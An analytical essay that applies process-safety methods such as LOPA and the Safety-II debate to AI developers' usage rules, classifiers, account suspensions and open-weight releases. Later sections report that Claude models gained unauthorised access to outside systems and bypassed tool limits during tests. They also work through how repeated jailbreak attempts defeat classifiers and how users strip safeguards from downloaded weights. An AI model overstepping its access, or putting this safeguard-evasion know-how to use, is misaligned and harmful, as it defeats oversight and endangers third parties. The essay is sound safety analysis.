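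Dekker also describes a dilemma that he credits to David Woods and Lawrence Shattuck. People may cause an accident by sticking to an unsuitable procedure or by departing from it without knowing enough. In 1998 the crew of an airliner near Halifax, Nova Scotia, smelled burning and then saw smoke. The co-pilot wanted to descend quickly, but the captain insisted on working through the checklists. The fire spread, and all 229 people on board died. The crew could not have known how much time they had, or whether a hurried landing would succeed. Dekker argues that stricter enforcement of procedures makes people slower to adapt when they need to.

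Whether strict supervision reduces mistakes overall depends on how often the procedure suits the job. Suppose strictly supervised crews depart from the procedure in 1 of every 100 jobs it suits, and follow it in 80 of every 100 it doesn't. Crews with more freedom make the first mistake 5 times in 100 and the second 20 times in 100. If the procedure is unsuitable for 1 per cent of jobs, the strict crews make about 18 mistakes in 1,000 jobs and the freer crews about 52. If it is unsuitable for 10 per cent, the figures are 89 and 65. At these rates, the freer crews make fewer mistakes once the procedure is unsuitable for more than about 6 per cent of jobs. Measuring the free space first is correct for almost every transfer, so the depot would gain little by making that step optional.

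*The Emperor has no clothes* (Cooper, 2020) lists four meanings of "resilience" that Woods distinguished. One is the ability to stretch when a surprise pushes a system to its limits, which is the opposite of brittleness. A brittle plant runs well in the conditions its designers expected and fails abruptly outside them. Adding rules can make a plant more brittle if operators learn to wait for instructions in situations the rules don't cover.

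This objection applies to hardware at least as much as to procedures. An operator can reinterpret a written rule that does not fit the situation, but an interlock follows its fixed logic regardless. At Warsaw, the pilots knew they were on the ground, but the interlock still kept them from using reverse thrust. Safety-II therefore gives companies a reason to keep people able to intervene, but no reason to prefer a written rule to a device for a task that never changes.

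Hollnagel and colleagues wrote mainly about healthcare, and they accept that people need to adjust much less in well-engineered systems, such as aviation and manufacturing. They also expect many existing safety methods to remain in use alongside the new ones. Filling a fuel tank is therefore far from the best example for their argument. Starting up a refinery unit is a better one, because the crews at Texas City had a practical reason to depart from their procedure.

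*Working to rule, or working safely?* (Hale and Borys, 2013) reviews research since 1986 on managing workplace safety rules and describes two models. In the top-down model, experts write fixed rules that limit what operators may do, and managers try to suppress violations. In the bottom-up model, rules develop from the experience of operators, who adapt them to local conditions. Hale and Borys recommend combining the two. The depot could do this by having a fixed rule that nobody starts a transfer without a measurement, while letting operators help write the measurement procedure and ask for changes to it.

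### Replies to Safety-II

Leveson, an engineer at MIT, accuses Hollnagel of attacking a view that engineers do not hold. She says engineers automate tasks that need strict repetition and keep people in the system because people can vary what they do. This describes good design, but not every plant follows it. The tower at Texas City, for example, had no automatic shutdown for high liquid level.

Leveson also defends procedures and physical constraints. Pilots in an emergency have no time to reason from first principles, so they need steps that someone worked out beforehand. An interlock can stop people from restarting equipment before maintenance is complete, which would have helped the night shift on Piper Alpha. Leveson accepts that such constraints sometimes do harm. The cockpit door lock that protects pilots from attackers also kept out the people who might have stopped a suicidal Germanwings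 pilot. She thinks the lock is still worth having because attacks are more likely.

Leveson argues that people can adapt only if the design gives them the necessary information and controls. She describes autopilots that compensated for a failing engine until they no longer could, leaving the pilots too little time to react. Telling the operator at Illiopolis to be more adaptable would not have helped either without some indication of which reactor was running. Leveson is promoting her own approach, Safety-III, but this point does not depend on it.

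Cooper, a safety consultant, found no peer-reviewed evidence that Safety-II or related movements reduce accidents, and no new practical method apart from one for mapping how work varies. He wants field experiments to test whether workplaces with more capacity to adapt are safer.

Cooper also warns against taking comfort from high success rates. Hollnagel and colleagues illustrate their case with an activity that goes right 9,999 times in 10,000. If one in every 10,000 transfers at the depot caused a fatal overflow, the depot would average 0.01 fatal overflows a year, 100 times its target. Studying successful transfers could still help the depot learn how operators catch mistakes, but a high success rate would not show that the tank was safe enough.

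His evidence against giving workers more freedom is weak. He cites studies of deep-sea fishing in which skippers with sole authority kept fishing as conditions worsened, and another study in which fatal accidents halved under formal safety arrangements. Skippers who profit from a larger catch are not a fair test of Safety-II, and the fleets may have differed in other ways.

One of the few trials took place in Australian supermarkets. Oberg (2017), in *The Woolworths Project*, describes how researchers at Griffith University divided 30 stores into three groups of ten for a year. One group kept the company's safety procedures. The second dropped every safety rule the law did not require, and the third did the same and also held workshops on managing safety locally. Of the 20 stores free to choose, 19 stopped using the monthly pack of checklists and other safety paperwork. Most of their managers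 said they spent more time discussing safety with staff, and staff in the workshop group felt more in control of safety.

Oberg calls the trial controlled but does not describe assigning stores at random. All the stores also kept their legally required rules, and a supermarket has no hazard comparable to a full petrol tank. The trial's injury results therefore cannot be used to predict what would happen if a depot dropped its tank-filling procedure. The trial is better evidence that staff can stop completing forms they consider useless without losing interest in safety.

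### Crediting people and crediting documents

The critics make a good case that people contribute a great deal to safety, but this does not justify giving a written procedure its own factor in a LOPA, and most of their evidence is against doing so. If operators keep a plant safe by adapting the procedure, an analyst cannot predict what they will do by reading it. Dekker writes that procedures "are not the work itself", which is consistent with PSA's refusal to treat a procedure as a barrier element.

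An analyst can credit a well-drilled response to a particular alarm, but a general ability to cope with surprises has no set signal, action or time limit, so nobody can test it against a PFD of 0.1. A factor for this ability would also count some successes twice, because an error rate from the depot's own records already reflects the times when an operator noticed a problem and fixed it before starting the transfer.

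Hollnagel and colleagues would object to the calculation itself. They argue that people do not simply work or fail as components do, and that numbers based on the opposite assumption have "illusory precision". The errors that Chambers and his colleagues found in LOPA studies support their point about precision. But a company still has to decide whether its tank needs a SIL 1 or a SIL 2 shut-off, and Safety-II offers no other way to calculate the answer. It makes sense to use the rough numbers cautiously and also watch how people really work, because watching them can reveal causes and shared weaknesses that the analyst missed.

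### Evidence from injury studies

Studies of ordinary workplace injuries support ranking engineered controls highest. Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues (2022), in *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, reviewed 100 studies of 120 interventions. Sixteen were randomised trials, 30 compared groups before and after a change, and 54 tracked results over time. Engineered controls reduced injuries more than other approaches, especially when nobody at the workplace had to decide to use them. Programmes that combined several measures had moderate to strong effects, particularly if they included engineering. Safety training was ineffective without other measures.

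Dyreborg and colleagues note that the weaker programmes often tried to prevent every kind of injury through general training, while the stronger ones dealt with a hazard at its source, so part of the difference in results may come from choosing a specific target. Only about a third of the studies were of high quality, and the literature search ended in July 2015. The review also had too little evidence on administrative controls to support firm conclusions, so it does not show how much worse a specific, well-enforced procedure would be than a device.

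Training has had more study. Robson, Stephenson and colleagues (2012), in *A systematic review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety training*, found 22 randomised trials and drew conclusions from the better ones:

| Outcome | Studies | Median effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Safer behaviour | 6 | 1.09 |
| Better health (fewer symptoms, illnesses and injuries) | 5 | −0.04 |

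Training had a large effect on behaviour. If behaviour follows a normal distribution, the average trained worker did better than about 86 per cent of untrained workers. Nearly half of the estimates behind that figure came from one Swedish study of computer users, but counting each study once gives a similar median effect of 1.16. The effect on health was close to zero. Training supermarket staff to use box cutters and training farmers in safety each produced an effect of 0.06.

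Some of the trials may have been too small or too short to detect a benefit to health. Most of the courses were also brief. Of the 34 for which the number of sessions was reported, 23 had only one. Robson and colleagues recommend that employers continue training but not expect it to improve health much. A site that sees safer behaviour after a course therefore has reason to measure its error rate again, but not to assume that accidents have fallen by the same proportion.

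These studies mostly concern cuts, falls, strains and similar harm. Major accidents are too rare for the same kind of trial. If researchers followed 1,000 depots for ten years, and each depot just met the hypothetical depot's target, they would expect one fatal overflow. Even if half of the depots had hardware and half had only procedures, a single accident could not show which was better. A depot has to compare the two by measuring how often its shut-off fails or is out of service, and how often its operators skip the free-space check or get it wrong.

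## Assessing an AI safety argument that relies on usage rules

A depot can watch its operators and count how often they skip the free-space check. A company that sells access to an AI model may have millions of users and meet almost none of them. Its usage rules forbid activities such as developing weapons or breaking into computer systems. When the company argues that its model is safe enough to release, a reviewer has to decide how much those rules lower the risk.

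### What developers claim

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, proposes defending a model's release with a safety case, the kind of documented argument Cullen wanted from offshore companies after Piper Alpha. A developer can argue that its model is too weak to help an attacker much. Otherwise, it has to show that its safeguards keep the risk tolerable. Developers make similar arguments in risk reports, which cover a company's models as a whole, and in system cards, which describe tests of a new model.

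Usage rules take several forms. An acceptable-use policy binds people who use the developer's own service. A licence binds anyone who downloads a model the developer has published. A company that builds a product on the developer's model may have to pass the terms on to its customers, much as chemical suppliers pass on safety data sheets. The developer has least control over a downloaded model, because it can neither take copies back nor see how people use them.

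### How much weight the rules carry in current documents

Published safety arguments give usage rules almost no weight of their own. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists the usage policy and its enforcement first among the baseline protections for weaker models. But Anthropic believes these models add little to the risk of a chemical or biological catastrophe because they could not help an attacker much even with full access. For stronger models, it leaves the usage policy off the list and relies on classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers), payments to outsiders who find ways past them, vetting of exempt users, and security against theft.

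The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* recommends that developers restrict what such models do, or quickly detect and act on breaches of the usage policy. Developers should also make a strong case that users cannot reliably get around these measures. For future models that could automate research, it also recommends a usage policy for the developer's own staff, with controls or monitoring to stop even the chief executive from circumventing it.

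Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released in September, describes the usage policy in one sentence and does not claim that it reduces risk. The policy mainly helps define which harmful requests the company tests. An earlier card, for Claude Fable 5, explains why a rule may not be enough. According to a passage in Hacker News' *System Card* discussion, Anthropic's terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but the company added technical safeguards to avoid helping "the actors most willing to violate these terms".

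OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says that safeguards adapted to each model sufficiently minimise the risks from its high capability in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI judges this by estimating how likely severe harm is with the safeguards in place. A usage rule could support such a claim only with evidence that the rule makes severe harm less likely.

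The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Commission says the chapter is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. Signatories agree to use safeguards that withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them. The code's examples include filtering requests, training models to refuse, and limiting access to vetted users, but not usage policies, which appear in a separate form for documenting a model. An unenforced usage rule could hardly meet the chapter's standard, because a user can defeat it by ignoring it.

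Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, set out the most detailed argument. Their hypothetical developer has to show that an AI assistant does not raise the risk of large-scale harm above a threshold. The attackers are novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. The developer uses six safeguards:

- training the model to refuse
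- identity checks
- classifiers
- account bans and reports to the police
- rewards for reporting jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past the safeguards
- rapid repair of the weaknesses that jailbreaks reveal

A usage rule is not among them. Terms of service appear only in an appendix, as a ground for banning someone.

Their calculation resembles a LOPA:

Expected harm a year = attempts a year × average chance of success × harm per success

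Testers measure how long it takes to get past the safeguards. The longer it takes, the more attackers give up before they succeed, so a safeguard earns credit by delaying them. Ignoring a rule takes no time, so an unenforced rule can change the result only by reducing the number of attempts.

### Applying the tests for a protection layer

In 2023, Leonie Koessler and Jonas Schuett suggested that companies developing advanced AI use techniques from other safety-critical industries, including bow-tie analysis, which maps the barriers between a cause and its consequences. But neither Clymer and colleagues nor Anthropic uses LOPA's tests to judge a usage rule. Conclusions drawn from applying those tests are therefore inferences from process safety rather than findings from AI research.

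Like any written procedure, a usage rule that forbids weapons work cannot detect a danger or stop it. If a user asks for help with a weapon, the user gets the answer unless the model refuses, a classifier blocks it or a member of staff closes the account.

The rule is also not independent of the initiating event when the misuse is deliberate. It works only if the user follows it, and a user who decides to misuse the model has also decided to break the rule. An alarm lacks independence in the same way if the operator who must respond to it is the one who started the bad transfer. In THERP's terms, dependence is complete, so the rule's PFD against that user is 1.

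A usage rule may deter some people from attempting misuse, which would lower the frequency of the initiating event, but the developer would need evidence of this. Enforcement cases cannot provide it, because a person who is deterred leaves no case to report. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes malicious operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including scams, cyberattacks and biological misuse. These cases show that some people ignore the rules.

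The rule must also be independent of the other layers. Anthropic tests new models on harmful requests in areas its usage policy covers. If the policy left out a dangerous use, the tests might also miss it, and account reviewers would have no rule to apply. An analyst who counted the policy, the tested refusals and the account reviews as separate layers would overlook this shared weakness. Anthropic reduces the problem for weapons by basing its classifiers on an analysis of how attackers might proceed.

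Finally, the company must be able to audit a layer. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) says the company may take action "if we learn" that a user has broken its policies. A developer that does not monitor use will learn of few breaches, and it may have no way to monitor a model that people download under a licence. A count of detected breaches is not a failure rate, because the developer doesn't know how many breaches it missed or how many people were tempted to break the rule but obeyed it.

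A usage rule therefore fails every test and earns no independent credit against deliberate misuse.

### A thousand careless users and ten deliberate ones

Suppose users of an AI service misuse it carelessly 1,000 times a year and deliberately 10 times. Careless misuse leads to severe harm once in 100,000 cases, and deliberate misuse once in 100. The developer introduces a clear usage rule, which halves careless misuse but does not reduce deliberate misuse.

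| Type of misuse | Cases a year before the rule | Cases after | Severe harms a year before | Severe harms after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 1,000 | 500 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| Deliberate | 10 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Total | 1,010 | 510 | 0.11 | 0.105 |

Total misuse falls by almost half, but the risk of severe harm falls by less than 5 per cent. A developer that reported only the total could truthfully call the rule a success and still give a false impression of safety.

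An analyst who gave the rule a PFD of 0.1 and applied it to every case would estimate 0.011 severe harms a year, but the true figure is 0.105. Company G's analyst made the same kind of mistake by applying a staff-training factor to equipment failures. Even the reduction in careless misuse is valid only if the 1,000 cases date from before the rule.

The result depends on how often careless misuse causes severe harm. If it did so once in 1,000 cases, the rule would cut the total from 1.1 to 0.6 a year. A rule against letting a model run a chemical plant unsupervised might be of this kind, since an honest engineer could cause a disaster by breaking it and would probably obey it once they knew the reason for it.

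Deterrence would also change the answer. If the rule persuaded one of the ten deliberate misusers to give up, it would prevent 0.01 severe harms a year, twice as many as it prevents by halving careless misuse. A developer that wants credit for reducing severe risk should therefore look for evidence of how the rule affects deliberate misusers, which surveys of ordinary users' compliance will not provide.

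### What the rules are good for

Developers can reply that usage policies are written for honest users, who are the majority, and are not expected to stop terrorists. Honest users can learn things from a rule that they cannot learn from a classifier. For example, Anthropic says in its usage policy that a blocked request does not in itself mean that the user broke a rule, and it invites people with legitimate work in biology or security to apply for different safeguards. Without that information, a biologist whose requests were blocked might conclude that the work was forbidden.

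Rules also assign duties. If a hospital builds a service on a developer's model, the terms of use can make the hospital responsible for checking the model's advice and reporting misuse. As with a contractor's procedures, someone has to verify that the hospital does both. The developer can claim a lower rate of careless misuse if it has evidence that the hospital carries out these duties.

The strongest reply is that rules give a developer grounds to suspend users. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic banned the accounts in every case it described. Without a written rule, staff might hesitate over borderline cases or treat similar users differently, and a suspended customer could argue more easily for getting the account back. The rule supports the suspension much as a troubleshooting guide supports an operator's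 response to an alarm.

The credit still belongs to the rule and its enforcement together. Suppose the developer detects and suspends half of the deliberate misusers before they can do harm, so that severe harm from deliberate misuse falls from 0.1 to 0.05 a year. An analyst who then halves the estimate again for the rule, to 0.025, counts the rule's effect twice, because the suspensions already include it. Clymer and colleagues avoid this by testing bans separately and adding the time a banned user would lose.

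One part of Anthropic's argument relies on administrative controls. In February 2026, Anthropic allowed one life sciences company up to 10,000 exemptions from its classifiers, and a few hundred other users also had exemptions. Government customers with US security clearances could use models without the classifiers as well. For commercial users, Anthropic relies on vetting, security requirements and continued monitoring, and considers misuse of an exemption unlikely, "though not implausible". This gives the controls informal credit for reducing risk, and a reviewer should ask how often the vetting has approved someone it should have rejected.

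A developer can also rely on such measures by accident. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers did not run on traffic from Anthropic's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people had access. thezvi (2026) explains in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the traffic was labelled for internal use. For almost a year, safety depended more on the vetting of these workers and the model's refusals than the safety argument assumed.

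### Where the comparison with process safety fails

Attackers, like saboteurs, choose when to act, and they also adapt. This undermines LOPA's arithmetic more than its tests for what counts as a protection layer, because no failure rate is needed to see that a usage rule cannot block a model's answer.

Whether a tank overflows doesn't depend on whether its shut-off is working, so if the shut-off is unavailable one day in ten, about one overflow in ten gets past it. Anthropic once expected highly effective, publicly known jailbreaks for its classifiers to be available on at most one day in five to ten. But an attacker who tried every day during a 60-day project could find a working jailbreak on six days even at the lower rate, so a PFD of 0.1 would be misleading. Anthropic responds that a novice building a biological weapon would need help with dozens of queries over weeks or months, which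 makes brief access less useful. It also said in February 2026 that it had learned of no public jailbreak of this kind since the previous May.

Attackers also learn from each other. If ten people attack separately each year and each has a one in ten chance of getting past the safeguards, an average of one succeeds per year. If the first to succeed publishes the method, the other nine may succeed too. Clymer and colleagues assume that attempts are independent and that their number is fixed. They call the calculation a "toy model" and acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, but they believe developers can choose cautious versions. In one simulation, a jailbreak that defeated every safeguard took three months to push the risk over the threshold. The developer in their example therefore keeps testing after release and corrects any problem within a month. By contrast, a LOPA analyst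 would normally treat a PFD as constant until the next review.

An analyst also has no stable number of attempts to start the calculation with, comparable to the depot's 100 transfers a year. The January edition of Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025. The figure for the first half of 2026 was 11.4 million, nearly eight times as many. Misuse may have grown, but the company may also have gained users or become better at detecting breaches, and some bans may be for using the service from an unsupported country. An analyst therefore cannot convert these totals into a frequency of dangerous attempts.

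The failures that matter are too rare to measure. If ten deliberate attempts in a year all failed, each attempt's chance of success could still be as high as 26 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, and a real developer would not know how many attempts there had been. Anthropic's investigators found no jailbreaks for sale in private forums, but the company admits that they may not have got into the right ones.

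Developers can make up for some of this by paying people to attack their classifiers and counting how many attacks succeed. The same method doesn't work for a usage rule, because testers who are told to ignore the rule can't show how often users would follow it.

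## Turning an AI usage rule into an automated control

A usage rule earns no credit while it depends on the user choosing to obey it, but a developer can build software that enforces the rule automatically. Under Chambers's test for any protection layer, that software must detect the forbidden use, decide what to do, and act in time.

A developer can automate a rule against helping with cyberattacks by using a classifier to score how likely each request is to break the rule. Other software then withholds the answer whenever the score is above a threshold the developer sets. A classifier that only recorded its scores would not stop any answers, just as an alarm in an empty control room would not stop an accident. Closing the user's account the next morning is too late if the user needed only one answer, though it may be soon enough if the user needs help for weeks.

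Setting the threshold is a trade-off, like setting the depot's alarm level. A lower threshold catches more attackers but blocks more honest users.

### What classifiers have achieved in tests

An input classifier checks the request before the model answers. An output classifier checks the answer as the model produces it and can stop it partway.

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, described in early 2025, screen both the user's prompts and the model's responses. Anthropic used a language model to turn a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects, the "constitution", into training examples for both classifiers. Because they share this list, both will probably miss any subject it leaves out, so an analyst can't multiply their miss rates to estimate how often both will fail.

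Their successor, Constitutional Classifiers++ (January 2026), judges each answer together with the question. A lightweight first check covers all the traffic and passes anything suspicious to a stronger classifier. This saves computing, but a request gets through if either stage misses it. If the first stage misses 2 per cent of dangerous requests and the second misses 3 per cent of the rest, the system misses 1 − (0.98 × 0.97), or about 5 per cent. Multiplying the two miss rates would wrongly give 0.06 per cent.

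Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes a broader set of classifiers that the company launched in June 2026. They cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model. When a classifier detects such a request, an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead, and the user is told.

| System | Result against attacks | Effect on ordinary use |
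|---|---|---|
| Constitutional classifiers (2025) | Success rate of 10,000 machine-written attacks fell from 86% to 4.4% | Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ (January 2026) | Testers found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts | 0.05% of requests refused |
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | No universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of an outside bounty programme | Under 5% of sessions switched to the weaker model |

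A universal jailbreak is a method of using the model as if it had no safeguards. The first system added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model, and its successor adds about 1 per cent.

The rows measure different things, so they don't show a trend. The 4.4 per cent is a miss rate on a fixed set of attacks, whereas the later tests used people who could learn from each attempt. People also did better against the first system than the machine-written attacks did. In a public trial in February 2025, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight forbidden questions. Four got answers to all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

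Outside testers had less success with Fable 5. One of Anthropic's partners sent it single requests for help with cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none of them. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short initial test. Finding no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours of testing is also compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a rate of about one every 330 hours. Anthropic thinks preventing all such jailbreaks is probably impossible, and aims to make them so slow and costly that it can catch attackers before they succeed.

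Fable 5's classifiers were so cautious that honest users often got the weaker model. Silicon Canals reported that within a day of the launch, they were diverting routine questions about mitochondria, mRNA vaccines and cancer. Anthropic had chosen to divert most requests in biology and chemistry until it could narrow the classifiers. The figure of under 5 per cent is an average over all users, so a biologist might still be diverted in most sessions.

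Diverting a request to a weaker model does less harm to an honest user than refusing it, so a developer can set a lower threshold, but it also gives less protection. Suppose the classifiers catch 95 of 100 dangerous requests, and the weaker model gives useful help with a tenth of those 95. Attackers then get help with 14.5 requests: 9.5 from the weaker model and the 5 that the classifiers missed. If the developer had refused the 95, attackers would have got help with only 5. To claim credit for diversion, the developer has to test the weaker model on the same requests.

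### Why a miss rate is not a PFD

A tank that fills too far makes one demand on its shut-off. An attacker can make many attempts, and may need only one to succeed. If the classifier misses a share m of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

| Miss rate per attempt | 2 attempts | 6 attempts | 50 attempts | 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
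| 5% | 10% | 26% | 92% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 2% | 6% | 39% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 5% | 39% |

A classifier that blocks 95 per cent of attempts has a probability of failure on demand of 0.92 against someone who tries 50 times. That probability stays below 0.1, the figure analysts allow for a good operator response, only if the attacker has to stop after two attempts.

Suspending accounts is one way to make attackers stop. Suppose the developer closes an account after three blocked requests. If the classifier misses 5 per cent of an attacker's requests, the attacker has a 14 per cent chance of success before losing the account, and needs 17 accounts to make 50 attempts. If opening another account is free and takes a minute, suspension achieves little. If it requires a new payment card and proof of identity, and half of the attackers give up each time they lose an account, their overall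 chance of success is about 25 per cent. Even if no attackers came back, their chance would be 14 per cent, so the developer also needs a better classifier. If the classifier misses only 1 per cent of requests and half of the attackers return each time, the chance falls to about 6 per cent.

Under strict suspension, some honest users would also lose their accounts. If the classifier wrongly blocks a random 0.05 per cent of harmless requests, someone who sends 1,000 of them a year has about a 1.4 per cent chance of three wrongful blocks in that time. Among a million such users, the developer would close about 14,000 accounts. Researchers who work on sensitive subjects would lose their accounts far more often. The developer could let old blocks expire, or have someone review the account before closing it.

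Rate limits allow time for that review. If an account can send only two flagged requests a day and the review takes three days, the attacker gets six attempts and, at the 5 per cent miss rate, a 26 per cent chance of success. A same-day review would leave two attempts and a 10 per cent chance. Without a limit, the attacker could make all 50 attempts before anyone reviewed them.

Real attempts are not independent. The formula overstates the attacker's chance of success when the same request fails every time it is sent, and understates it when the attacker learns from each failure. The chance of success also depends on how much help the attacker needs. If a project requires ten separate answers and the attacker gets 50 independent tries at each, the chance of obtaining all ten is 0.92 to the tenth power, or about 45 per cent. A universal jailbreak would provide all ten at once. Testers therefore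 look for universal jailbreaks as well as counting individual failures, and a developer should report both.

### Reviewers as operators

A staff member who reviews flagged requests is in much the same position as an operator answering an alarm, and must meet the same conditions for time, instructions and practice. The volume of alarms is usually harder to manage than any of these.

Suppose a service has a million sessions a day, ten of them dangerous, and its classifier flags 5 per cent of all sessions and catches nine of the dangerous ones. Reviewers see 50,000 sessions a day, of which about one in 5,500 is dangerous. If each reviewer can handle 100 a day, the developer needs 500 reviewers, and most will go months without seeing a real case. If the classifier flagged only 0.05 per cent of sessions and still caught nine, five reviewers would be enough, and about one flagged session in 56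 would be dangerous. A developer with a broad classifier therefore has to let software block or divert most flagged requests and reserve people for the most serious ones.

Reviewers never see what the classifier misses, so the developer needs another source of information to catch those cases. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and similar models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks that are spread over many requests. A search of those records could find an attacker whose individual requests all looked harmless, though probably not before the model had answered the first ones.

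The developer can drill its reviewers by mixing planted cases into their work without telling them. As with drills for operators, 29 successes in a row would support a PFD of 0.1, provided the reviewer responded quickly enough each time to stop a real attacker. Unlike the card drills, planted cases also test whether the reviewer notices the problem.

### Which controls can count separately

Identity checks happen before a user sends any request. Anthropic offers Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards, only to organisations it has approved, such as companies that defend critical software. It also planned to let a small number of life scientists use Fable 5 without its biology and chemistry safeguards. For these users the identity check replaces the classifier, so an analyst cannot multiply the failure probabilities of the two. If the check wrongly approves a dangerous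 applicant, the classifier that would have caught that person's requests is off.

| Control | Is it independent? | Can it stop the harm in time? | How could the developer audit it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | Not of each other, if both follow the same list | Yes, before the user has the answer | Repeat attack tests after every change to the model or classifier |
| Diversion to a weaker model | No, it relies on the classifier | Partly, because the weaker model may still help | Give the weaker model the diverted requests |
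| Identity check | Yes, unless approval turns the classifier off | Yes, but it won't notice if an approved user later turns hostile | Submit false applications and recheck approved users |
| Rate limit | Yes, if it counts every request, flagged or not | Not by itself, but it slows the attacker down | Test whether one person can exceed it by using several accounts |
| Account suspension | No, it relies on detection | Only for later attempts | Count how many suspended users return |
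| Human review | No, if reviewers see only flagged cases | Only if the review is faster than the attack | Plant test cases |

The classifier, the diversion, the suspension and the review of flagged cases are one layer with one PFD, because they all fail if the classifier misses the request. The developer should measure that PFD over a determined attacker's whole campaign, with every part switched on. A second layer must either have its own means of detection or need none, as with an identity check for users whose requests still go through the classifier.

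### Removing dangerous material from training

All these controls leave a dangerous ability in the model and try to stop people from using it. A developer can instead try to make the model less capable of harm, which is closer to the top of the hierarchy of controls. The Chinese company Moonshot took this approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released on its own service in October 2026. It planned to publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, by 4 November. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training, then tested how well several models could exploit real software flaws.

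| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

Like a smaller storage tank, the removal needs no cooperation from users, and it remains in effect wherever the model is used. But it reduced the number of tasks the model solved by only about a tenth, which rounds to no credit in a basic LOPA. The released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor, so the hazard grew despite the removal.

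One explanation is that the material was cut only from the later training. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with much more training. Cuts at that stage would not remove what K3 had already learned, and a model that gets better at ordinary programming may also get better at finding flaws in programs. A neighbour cannot enlarge the depot's tank, but someone with the model's weights could train it on the missing material.

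The score of DeepSeek's rival model further limits the benefit. An attacker who finds K3.1 Pro too weak can download that model instead, just as a customer refused by the depot can buy fuel elsewhere. Moonshot's stated aim allowed for this, since it was only to avoid pushing the limits of what free models can do.

### Why hosted controls do not follow a downloaded model

When people use a model through the developer's service, every request passes through the developer's computers, where classifiers can check it. Staff can also close a user's account. Someone who downloads the weights runs the model on their own computers, so there is no account to close and no classifier unless they install one. Forkast points out that Kimi K3, whose weights take up about 1.4 terabytes, can run on machines with no internet connection, beyond any central monitoring.

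A downloaded model may still refuse some requests because its developer trained it to, but users can quickly remove that training. K3 had little to remove, since the British and American government institutes that test AI found that its safeguards did not block work on cyberattacks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

Every control on the developer's service therefore has a PFD of 1 for a downloaded copy. A company that offers both a guarded service and the weights resembles a tank with two filling lines and a shut-off on only one. Suppose nine of ten attackers used the service and each had a one in ten chance of success, while the tenth downloaded the model and was certain to succeed. On average, 1.9 attacks would succeed instead of 10. But attackers can choose their route, and if all ten downloaded the model, the controls on the service would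 prevent none of the attacks. Other companies that host the model can add their own classifiers, but these apply only to their own customers.

This leaves the developer of an open model with two main options: reduce the model's dangerous abilities before release, or keep the weights private. A safety argument for releasing the weights should assume that users can remove every other safeguard.

### Replacing an instruction with isolation

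Developers also give rules to the models themselves, and a model can break a rule just as a user can. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems while Anthropic was testing their hacking skills. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the models online. The false instruction did not prevent the access, and it may have made matters worse by suggesting that the systems were not real.

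In October 2026 the company disclosed more cases, from other tests and from its staff's use of Claude. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups them into four kinds: running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, accessing data that required a fee or an access token, and bypassing limits on a web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. The company found minimal real-world impact and considered these cases much less serious than the earlier four.

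*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. The company could have written clearer instructions instead. *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (Europa Press, 2026) adds that the cut is to last until the company can guarantee control of its agents. A model on a test computer with no outside connection cannot reach a real website, whatever its assumptions or choices, much as a wall around a tank holds spilled fuel.

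People still have to set up the isolation, and a faulty set-up caused the four earlier incidents. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 tests a year, and in one of every 1,000 the model tries something harmful on a real website. If every test is online, that gives ten harmful attempts a year. If staff leave one test in 100 connected by mistake, the figure falls to 0.1, and a check before each test that finds nine in ten of those mistakes lowers it to 0.01. But one error could expose many tests at once, since the same outside partner had built all the tests in which the four incidents occurred.

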